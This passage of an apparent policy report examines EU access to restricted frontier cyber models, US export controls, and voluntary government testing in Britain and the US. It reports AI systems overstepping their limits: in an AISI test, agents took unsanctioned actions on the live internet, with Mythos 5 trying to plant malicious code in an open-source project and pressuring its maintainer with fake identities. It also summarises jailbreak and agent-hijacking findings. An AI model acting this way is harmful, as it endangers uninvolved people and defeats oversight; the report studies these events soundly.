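The EU first had to decide which of Regnier's three candidates would use the models. OpenAI's plan allowed for several of them. Anthropic offered Mythos only to ENISA, and there is no public sign that the AI Office also got access.

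They also had to agree on security, because a criminal who stole an ENISA employee's login could use the model to attack the networks the agency is trying to protect. Politico asked the Commission in May how it would prevent this, and Regnier promised the necessary precautions without describing any. Brussels had already been asking for the model, but in early June a source close to the talks said the EU side still needed a framework to guarantee "secure access", according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

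Heise online, citing the Financial Times, reported that the talks also covered how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. To find flaws in a network, the model has to examine the network's code or connect to it. If the model runs on Anthropic's computers, the company could end up with a list of weak points in European government systems. The EU would want limits on what Anthropic could keep and who could read it, even if the company had no wish to see such a list.

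Techzine reported in September that Anthropic's terms explicitly limit ENISA to using the model for defence. The full terms are not public, so it isn't clear whether ENISA may build working attacks to test how capable the model is, or share what it learns with the AI Office.

### Defending networks and judging a model's risk

A cyber defender wants to know whether Mythos can find the flaws in a hospital's software and help fix them, while a regulator wants to know how much damage attackers could do with the model and whether the developer's safeguards would stop them.

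The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, distinguishes testing for cyber defence, which shows whether a model suits a particular security task, from evaluation under the AI Act, which assesses the risks from the model and how well the provider has reduced them. The Commission notes that the two require different skills and resources.

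Under the plan, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, are to open a secure platform by the end of 2026 for trying out AI in cyber defence. Public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure could use it to test models on simulated networks. A separate "evaluation capacity", due in 2027, would assess systemic risk and support the AI Office.

ENISA's access to Mythos 5 looks much more like defensive testing than supervision, given the agency's role and the limits on use. OpenAI's offer was harder to classify because the company emphasised defensive tools, while the Commission said access would let it "follow deployment of the model very closely", which sounds more like supervision.

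One good model can often replace another for defence. TechRepublic argued in May, based on tests by the British institute, that GPT-5.5 would protect European institutions about as well as Mythos. If so, the lack of Mythos harmed European defenders less than the angrier MEPs feared. But a regulator can learn little about Mythos's safeguards by testing GPT-5.5. The long wait therefore probably hindered the assessment of Anthropic's model more than the defence of Europe's networks.

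Some press coverage confuses the two kinds of access. The Next Web presented ENISA's tests as an early example of the AI Act in action, and wrote that Article 55 lets regulators examine models with systemic risk. Article 55 only sets duties for providers. The Commission, not ENISA, has the power to evaluate models, under Article 92.

ENISA got access through negotiation. Anthropic made its offer two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Regnier credited "constructive" talks with the company and did not mention a formal request under the Act. So the tests don't show how quickly a developer would comply with a legal order, or how much it would have to reveal.

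### Why OpenAI moved faster

Anthropic said it was cautious because the model could be misused. In June it said that no developer, as far as it knew, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone, and that this included Anthropic itself. The risk of misuse explains why Anthropic restricted the model, but not why it left out the EU while giving access to the British institute and dozens of companies.

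Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers, with as little risk of leaks and as little bureaucracy as possible. Law called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared to a British institute with a proven record. His explanation is an outsider's guess, but it fits the long discussion of secure access that followed.

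Anthropic's criteria for choosing partners may also have mattered. It wanted organisations whose own software could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. For most of the new partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. ENISA mostly advises others and does not maintain software on that scale, so it did not fit well into a programme designed for companies to fix their own code. Anthropic has not given this as a reason.

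There is better evidence that the US government delayed access. Schaefer reported in May that Washington opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds, and Anthropic says it worked closely with the government for several weeks before the June expansion. The export order then stopped all access to Mythos 5 for part of June.

It is less clear how much the government contributed to the delay after 30 June. Techzine reported that Mythos 5 was still available only to approved US organisations at that point. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* also lists Project Glasswing participants among those who regained access. ENISA had been invited to join Glasswing, but the public accounts don't explain whether it counted as a participant while it was negotiating terms.

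OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be generous. LaCasse observed that competitors were positioning themselves as alternatives while EU access to frontier models was uncertain. The Cyber Action Plan introduced OpenAI's models to banks, telecoms companies and governments, all potential customers. OpenAI may also have wanted goodwill from its regulator. A month earlier, as Landauro noted, the Commission had said that ChatGPT should count as a large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The commercial motive is plausible but inferred from the timing. Osborne's public explanation was that AI companies should not be "the sole arbiters of cyber safety".

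The AI Office's upcoming enforcement powers probably helped the Commission with both companies. Regnier said in May that once the office had those powers in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed". The confirmation came less than six weeks after the powers began. However, OpenAI made its offer in May and Anthropic followed within weeks, both well before the August deadline. Both companies faced the same deadline, so it can't explain much of the difference between them. It may have encouraged Anthropic to finish the talks, but the Commission hasn't said so.

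Bertuzzi reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both preferred to have the British institute evaluate their models because it has no regulatory power. Their general wariness of regulators therefore does not explain the gap either.

Anthropic's caution and US opposition seem to best explain the delay until late May. After that, the unresolved security terms and the export order probably mattered more. The EU is partly responsible for the later delay, because it could have worked out its own security arrangements in April, before it had an offer.

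### After September

By early December 2026 ENISA had apparently not published any findings from its tests of Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing newly found flaws would help attackers until somebody fixed them. But the agency could say in general terms which version it tested, on what kinds of task, and whether the model was better than its existing tools. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether five months of effort were worth it. There was also no public sign that ENISA had gained access to any later restricted model.

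ENISA published a wider report on European cybersecurity in November. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 45% of the IT service providers surveyed took more than three months to patch critical systems. Slow patching limits what access to a model like Mythos can achieve, because a flaw found quickly may still stay open for months. Anthropic similarly said in June that the main bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and fixing them.

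The Commission wants to avoid negotiating access to each future model from scratch. In its action plan, it promises a "European Blueprint" for access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities by the end of 2026. The blueprint would set criteria for which European organisations should get access and what security they need. It should also encourage developers to tell the EU early about planned access programmes, and help organisations that already have access to a model share what they learn.

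The blueprint would have helped in April, when the two sides had no agreed terms to start from. But it is only guidance, and the Commission says it will create no new obligations for providers. The blueprint would not stop a developer from withholding a model from the EU.

The planned testing platform does not solve this problem either, because participants must bring their own keys to the models. If ENISA has no access to the next version of Mythos, it can't test that version on the platform.

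The Commission also wants the blueprint to include contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. This is sensible after what happened in June, though the action plan does not yet list the measures. For general use, the Commission will look into joint procurement, in which EU bodies and member states would buy access together. As a large customer, they might get clearer contract terms and more notice of changes than ENISA could negotiate alone. But a purchase contract would not protect their access if the US government ordered the developer to end it.

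## How US government decisions affect European access

The US government gave such an order in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department told the company to stop foreigners from using either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Anthropic's offer to ENISA still stood, but for the next 18 days the company needed the US government's permission to honour it.

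### The order of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on a Friday at 5:21pm Washington time (23:21 in Brussels). The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). It needed a licence to provide either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person" wherever located, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans lost access too because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

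The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

Accounts differ on what happened before the order. An administration official said the government had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it days before launch. Both accounts could be true if parts of the government disagreed.

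Some of the reported reasons for restricting the models could also apply to European organisations. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get to use the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The official who spoke to Axios said Mythos had to stay locked down until the US government had strengthened its own defences. On that reasoning, European agencies would have had to wait however trustworthy they were. US officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). These partners reportedly included a South Korean telecoms company, so being based in an allied country was apparently not enough to reassure US officials.

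### The legal basis, and whether it covered ENISA

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and export regulations allow a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

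The order covered ENISA, an EU agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls, defines a "foreign person" to include international organisations, foreign governments and their agencies, and any other body that is not incorporated in the United States or organised to do business there. ENISA therefore falls under the definition however it is legally classified. Mayer Brown notes that the requirement applied regardless of country or end use, so it made no exception for allies or for cyber defence.

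Anthropic could in theory have applied for a licence to serve ENISA. But on 18 June, four members of Congress were still asking Lutnick what criteria the department would use to grant one. In the same letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office, they also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies.

The order's legality is doubtful. Users of Fable 5 send questions over the internet and get answers, but never receive the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

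The government's best argument for treating access to a model as an export is probably that access allows distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on many answers from a stronger one. Access would then amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations don't count giving the finished program to a foreigner in the US as an export.

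A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government dropped the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. Even a strong legal case would have done little for ENISA, because a lawsuit can take months and the order took effect the evening it was issued.

### How the restrictions ended

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A few Glasswing partners | Public |
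| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | More than 100 approved US institutions | No customers |
| 1 July | Approved US institutions, with other partners still waiting | Public again, worldwide |
| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA has access | Public |

Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees from the controls. The controls still applied to every organisation the administration had not explicitly approved, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A French engineer at a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5, but ENISA could not.

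On 30 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the US government, and cooperate with it on protocols for these and future models. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Baran 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

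Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve ENISA, but it said the same day that it was still coordinating with the US government on access for Glasswing's other domestic and international partners. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 July that the company's invitation had not yet led to "effective access". The US government therefore probably caused some of the delay in July as well.

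On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the US government's request but without any public order. It told officials who the partners were and described the restriction as a short-term step. A European agency left off such a list loses access just as it would under an export ban, but has no order to challenge in court.

### The European response

The Commission said on 14 June that it was assessing the effect on European users, and warned that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. The immediate damage to ordinary users was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. Cyber defenders had more to lose. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the problem, because allies were supposed to be using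 the models to strengthen their defences at exactly that time.

Virkkunen replied on 15 June that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". She asked for cooperation on powerful models but also said the episode showed the need for technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports that the Commission had already proposed favouring European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI.

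Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was more conciliatory two days later at the G7 summit in Evian, France, where Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was in the audience. She said it was in both sides' interest for their citizens and companies to be able to use the best models safely, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. ENISA officials were due to join a meeting with Anthropic in San Francisco the next day. The EU also negotiated directly with the White House, The Next Web (2026) reported on 25 June.

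The order still dominated the questions at the internal market committee's hearing on 14 July, two weeks later. Dirk Gotink, a Dutch MEP, said the transatlantic partnership was "not as solid as we always expected". White reports that Van Sparrentak asked what Anthropic was doing to keep its model from being "weaponized for geopolitical gain".

Greenberg acknowledged that the past month had brought "additional geopolitical complexity". He said Anthropic would work with the US government towards a framework that gave customers and governments predictability. He was fairly candid, since he did not promise that Europeans would keep their access. An American company could hardly promise that, because it would have to obey the next US government order too.

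### The US voluntary framework

Ten days before the export order, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework by 1 August, under which developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. Developers and officials would also jointly choose "trusted partners" for early access, according to S&P Global (2026). The order was deliberately written without a licensing requirement, and it did not give the government a way to stop a release.

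The export order made the framework less voluntary in practice. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools" at its disposal if they did not follow the framework. He also said that an "is informed" letter, unlike an ordinary licence application, did not need sign-off from other departments. The government could therefore act again just as quickly.

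Shortly before the August deadline, the administration was still considering a joint proposal from OpenAI and Anthropic to cover all highly capable models, open or closed, according to Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*. It is unclear whether the administration finished the framework on time, or how its final terms apply to foreign partners.

The framework could help allies if US officials accepted ENISA and its national counterparts as trusted partners. European governments would then know when to expect a model and whom to ask. Sioli told MEPs that the EU's planned access blueprint would help choose trusted users, so the US and the EU may soon each have their own criteria, which they could try to align.

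As designed in June, the framework looks more likely to slow European access than to speed it up. The US government gets the model first and has a say in who gets it next, and the published outline doesn't set aside any access for allies. A developer that wants a quick release has good reason to leave out any foreign body whose inclusion US officials might question. Anthropic has also promised US officials early access to its safeguards and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. European officials will presumably learn about some of these jailbreaks later.

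### Trade and the push for global rules

The Commission needs Washington's goodwill to get restricted models while it enforces the AI Act against the companies that make them. McNamara's warning that the US administration could see enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests applies here too. The Commerce Department both controls exports and promotes American business abroad, so its officials could easily link model access to AI Act enforcement. There is no public evidence that they have offered access in exchange for softer enforcement, but the Commission might hesitate to fine an American developer while ENISA was waiting for that developer's next model.

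The EU would prefer international rules, but has so far failed to persuade Trump. It renewed its push for a global AI pact after the midterm elections in November, when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that von der Leyen called working with Congress an opportunity, but said it would take time. Virkkunen is pursuing international rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and argues that AI incidents often cross borders.

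The midterms will probably help less than EU officials hope. Trump still controls export policy, and Congress can't conclude an international agreement on its own. Congress could demand clearer criteria and proper notice, as the four members did in June. But if it passes the bill on remote access, the Commerce Department will have a firmer legal basis for cutting off foreign users.

### European models or an agreement with Washington

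Some Europeans concluded from the episode that Europe needs its own models. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* calls the suspension a real case of the "kill switch" Europeans had long feared, and compares it to Adobe cutting off Venezuela in 2019 after an order from Trump. France's domestic intelligence service has since announced it will replace the American data company Palantir with a French supplier, according to the German Marshall Fund.

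To protect itself this way, Europe would need a model good enough at finding software flaws to replace Mythos, and the computing power to run it without American permission. Storing a copy of an American model in Europe would not solve the problem, because sending the weights abroad is much more clearly an export than answering a question online. European governments would also have to buy the European model even when an American one was better. The same German Marshall Fund article describes full sovereignty as unachievable and predicts that Europe will move its national security data to its own systems while businesses keep using American ones.

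One proposal is a transatlantic forum, possibly a working group, to settle disputes over access before they escalate. The forum could build on a commitment in the EU-US trade framework to pursue mutual recognition on cybersecurity. Both sides would have to agree on common security standards and on who gets access. The hardest part is that the US would have to accept some limit on its freedom to act alone. Europe has something to offer in return, because American AI depends on chips made with Dutch lithography machines and the US needs allies' help to make its export controls work. At the G7, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for a US-led coalition with binding safety rules and structured access to advanced models.

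A European model would help defenders, but the AI Office would still have to judge the American models on the European market. The EU therefore needs some arrangement with the US government even if its own developers catch up.

An agreement is also the quicker option. The letter of 26 June shows that the Commerce Department can exempt named organisations, so a modest first step would be a standing exemption for ENISA and national cyber agencies, with notice before any cutoff. The US government could still cancel the exemption, so a European model would be a useful backup.

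## Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States, and why developers cooperate

Britain and the United States each have a public body that tests models by agreement with the developer and cannot fine a company that refuses. Their experience is the best available guide to what the EU could expect if it relied on cooperation alone.

The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency within the Commerce Department. The center began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. It has since changed its name again, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows, but nearly everything written about its work in 2026 calls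 it CAISI.

### The agreements

CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under the agreements, CAISI tests models before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

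The British arrangements are less uniform. AISI works voluntarily with OpenAI and Anthropic, and also lists a research memorandum with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

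None of these announcements mentions a penalty for a company that keeps a model back.

### What the testers saw and what they changed

The fullest accounts of the testing come from the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) appeared on the same day in September 2025. Government testers received, from one company or both:

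- prototypes of safeguards before they went live;
- versions of models with some or all safeguards removed;
- internal rules on which requests the model should refuse;
- design documents and lists of known weaknesses;
- live scores from the filters that look for misuse, or the written reasoning of the models that monitor users.

Real attackers have almost none of this. The extra information lets a small team find flaws much faster, although OpenAI points out that some of those flaws would be hard for an outsider to find.

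CAISI's best-documented success came from testing ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI understand the design, and it later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with a hijacking attack, which uses hidden instructions to take control of an agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, and would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

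The British institute worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025, through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. The two met about once a week, and the work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end, anyone trying to develop a general way around the safeguards would probably have triggered enough warnings for OpenAI to ban the account.

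Government testers also found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's safeguards, meaning a technique that defeats them across many kinds of request. It encoded harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack rather than patching the one example.

The companies chose which cases to publish, so these are presumably among the best. But the cases are specific, and both governments support the companies' accounts. NIST credits the testing with "concrete security improvements", and AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the depth of access. Neither company mentions a release that the testers delayed or stopped, so the cases are evidence that testers can improve safeguards, but not that they can hold back a dangerous model.

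### Who decides what the public learns

The British institute publishes many of its findings, including unwelcome ones. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On 28 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

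In the United States, the White House has a large say in testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report from June 2026 that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put Trump's new executive order into effect. In a letter included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd asked them to let CAISI publish again. He noted that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. NIST lists later model assessments, including two of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, so the pause seems to have mainly affected American models.

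The tests are also secret. On 3 August, a White House official said the administration had settled the details of its voluntary hacking tests, but did not immediately explain what they measure or how officials will report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, check the work.

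European officials can therefore learn quite a lot from British reports on American models, and very little from recent American ones.

### The models that Britain may have missed

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had not let the British institute test it beforehand, although comparable American organisations had access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch.

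The report that Anthropic withheld access to Mythos 5.1 from Britain's safety testing institute is probably true. Nobody involved has publicly confirmed it, but the first-hand evidence is consistent with it. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model names METR as an outside tester and mentions no government body. This is weak evidence, because the card describes outside testing in several sections. The British government's reply is stronger evidence. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro, for *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The spokesperson did not say that the institute had tested Mythos 5.1, which the government would have had good reason to mention.

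Anthropic gave no reason, but a likely one emerged three weeks later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the British institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

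| Model | Released in 2026 | Testing by the British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April, restricted | Published results the same month |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Before release, according to Anthropic |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, restricted | Reportedly none before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | White House reportedly asked for a delay |

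The official's claim is hard to reconcile with Astra, which the British institute did test before release. Perhaps US testers had finished with Astra early enough for OpenAI to share it, or perhaps the policy was less consistent than the official suggested. Either way, Britain still seems to have had to wait its turn, even though it has had a testing partnership with the US since 2024. The EU has no partnership with the US as close as Britain's, so it is unlikely to be treated better.

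Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects more of this and called any British AI strategy that relies on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "unserious". One month may be too little evidence for that judgment. The AI Security Institute was still publishing new work on both companies' models in late September and October, including Astra and Mythos 5.

### The test that reached real people

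In July 2026 the British institute discovered that its own testing had caused an incident. It had been comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions, across ten of the runs, that agents took on the live internet, outside the bounds of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

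In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert.

The agents did not break out of their test environment. The institute had given them internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking in order to see the models' full abilities. It acknowledges several mistakes of its own:

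- it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved;
- nobody was monitoring the runs live, so the behaviour went on for about three days;
- it had misconfigured some tasks, which led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules;
- it had not told the agents to leave real people alone.

The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It then contacted GitHub, which the agents had used, and other affected parties. It also published an account and said it planned to have METR review the incident independently. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding live monitoring.

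A government tester therefore has a duty of care to outsiders who never agreed to take part. The settings that make a test realistic, such as open internet access and missing safeguards, also make it dangerous. EU bodies will need the same controls before they test models this way, and someone other than the testers should check those controls. This matters even more for the Commission. If it caused an incident while testing a company's model, it would be investigating an event it was partly responsible for, and the company could reasonably argue that the Commission was not neutral.

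### Reasons to cooperate and reasons to hold back

The companies' best-supported reason to cooperate is technical help. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in May that companies can't run tests related to national security on their own, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Governments know things about weapons and foreign hackers that they can't tell company staff. The ChatGPT Agent case suggests that companies do benefit from this help, because skilled testers attacked OpenAI's product before a criminal tried to.

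Testing also makes a company look credible. Quartz reports that when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it said the US government, the British institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the models without finding a universal jailbreak. The export order still came three days later.

Developers may also cooperate because it helps them sell to governments, though there is less direct evidence for this motive. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement. A company that already works with CAISI presumably finds that process easier.

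Developers may also hope to avoid stricter rules. In May the Trump administration was considering mandatory reviews of new models, but Trump's June order kept them voluntary. The companies' earlier cooperation may have contributed to this result. This explanation fits OpenAI less well, because the company publicly called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI before release, according to The Decoder. A large developer that already submits its models may gain from a rule that makes its competitors do the same.

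Companies seldom explain why they limit their cooperation, so outsiders have to infer most of the reasons. An obvious one is speed, because the US framework's 30 days of early government access are a long time when competitors release something every few weeks. Another is secrecy, because a tester with a developer's safeguard designs and list of known weaknesses has much of what a thief or a rival would want. Chris Canal, who runs the testing firm EquiStamp, told Axios that people he worked with in the British government had several times left suddenly for jobs at OpenAI. A competitor of OpenAI might reasonably wonder what confidential knowledge they took with them.

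Bad publicity also harms developers, even when the tester can't fine them. The British institute's incident report made Mythos 5 look alarming. Anthropic withheld the next Mythos model from the institute soon afterwards, but there is no evidence that the report was the reason. OpenAI let the institute test Astra in the same period, and the reported White House policy is a better explanation for Anthropic's decision.

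### What changes when the tester can fine

The AI Office can offer some of the same rewards. A favourable view from the office would help a company's reputation, and the Commission promises signatories of the Code of Practice more trust. But the office does not yet have a record of finding flaws that developers missed, so it can offer little technical help. Companies would also take a risk that they don't take with AISI, because the Commission might use information they volunteer as evidence against them.

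The main argument for separating testers from enforcers is that companies may be less willing to share weaknesses with a regulator. A company that gives AISI a list of weak points gets help fixing them, but if it gives the same list to the AI Office, its lawyers will worry that the list looks like an admission of inadequate safeguards. The worry is greatest for material the law doesn't require the company to share, such as early prototypes and frank conversations between engineers. Separation would make less difference for technical documentation, which a developer already has to give the AI Office on request.

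Bertuzzi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic preferred the British institute because it has no regulatory power. This supports the argument, as does the depth of access they gave it. But the institute is also unusually skilled, which may matter more than its lack of power. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks it has more capacity overall than CAISI.

The American case fits the argument less well. CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the June export order, so a developer that shows CAISI a dangerous model is showing it to a department that can shut the model down. Developers have kept cooperating anyway, and Anthropic promised more cooperation to get the order lifted. Companies seem willing to work closely with a tester connected to an enforcer when the alternative is worse. Outsiders cannot tell whether developers are as open as before.

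The EU could partly separate testing from enforcement. ENISA, which negotiated its access to Mythos 5 and does not enforce the AI Act, could test models cooperatively and give the developer a short period to fix a flaw before the AI Office hears of it. But a regulator can't promise to ignore a serious danger, so the arrangement would need exceptions for urgent risks, and cautious company lawyers would focus on those exceptions. It still seems worth trying for ordinary flaws of the kind that OpenAI fixed in a day.

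Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, criticised voluntary testing after the Mythos 5.1 report. He said an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth", and called for mandatory independent tests. The case supports him in one important way, because Mythos 5.1 was the kind of model that an outside government would want to see early. Anthropic described it and its public version, Fable 5.1, as having the strongest hacking skills of any model it had released. The company had also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", partly because of that summer's incidents.

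However, the institute got to test Mythos Preview and Astra, which were also among the most capable models of their time. Cooperation seems to have failed in September because the US government wanted to go first, not because the models had become too dangerous to share. A British law requiring tests before release would have given the institute a right to insist on testing, but Anthropic would then have faced conflicting demands from two governments. It could have resolved the conflict by excluding British customers. The EU's market is bigger, so excluding its customers could cost Anthropic more, but the company could still do it.

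A legal right to test also can't easily produce weekly meetings or custom versions of a safeguard. It is useful as a fallback when a company refuses outright. The AI Office has this fallback and the British institute, AISI, doesn't, so the AI Office is in a better position as long as developers don't respond by giving it only the legal minimum.

### The international network

The EU already works with both institutes through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which develops shared testing methods. Its members also include Japan and South Korea, according to Christoph. In July 2025 AISI reported on a joint exercise that tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. The members published a list of agreed practices and open questions in early 2026, and met in Seoul that summer to continue the work.

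Shared testing methods are useful to the EU. If the AI Office knows how British testers configured a hacking test and how much computing power they allowed, it can judge their published results without repeating the work. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears, so two governments using different limits could easily reach different conclusions about the same model. Christoph adds that information gathered under the AI Act could help regulators elsewhere if the EU produces it in a form they can reuse.

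But the network has no public arrangement for giving its members access to unreleased models. The British and American institutes agreed to share access with each other, yet Britain still faced the reported delay in September. In July 2026 the two jointly assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The EU could propose similar joint tests of models that are already public. These would not need the US government's permission and would give the AI Office's staff practice alongside more experienced testers.

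## Incident reports and the Act's reach over unreleased models

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each told the Commission that models they were testing had broken into outside organisations' systems. A developer can legally turn down a voluntary test, but the AI Act requires it to report a serious incident. Lawyers disagree about whether that duty covers unreleased models, and some of the most dangerous testing involves such models.

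### What counts as a serious incident

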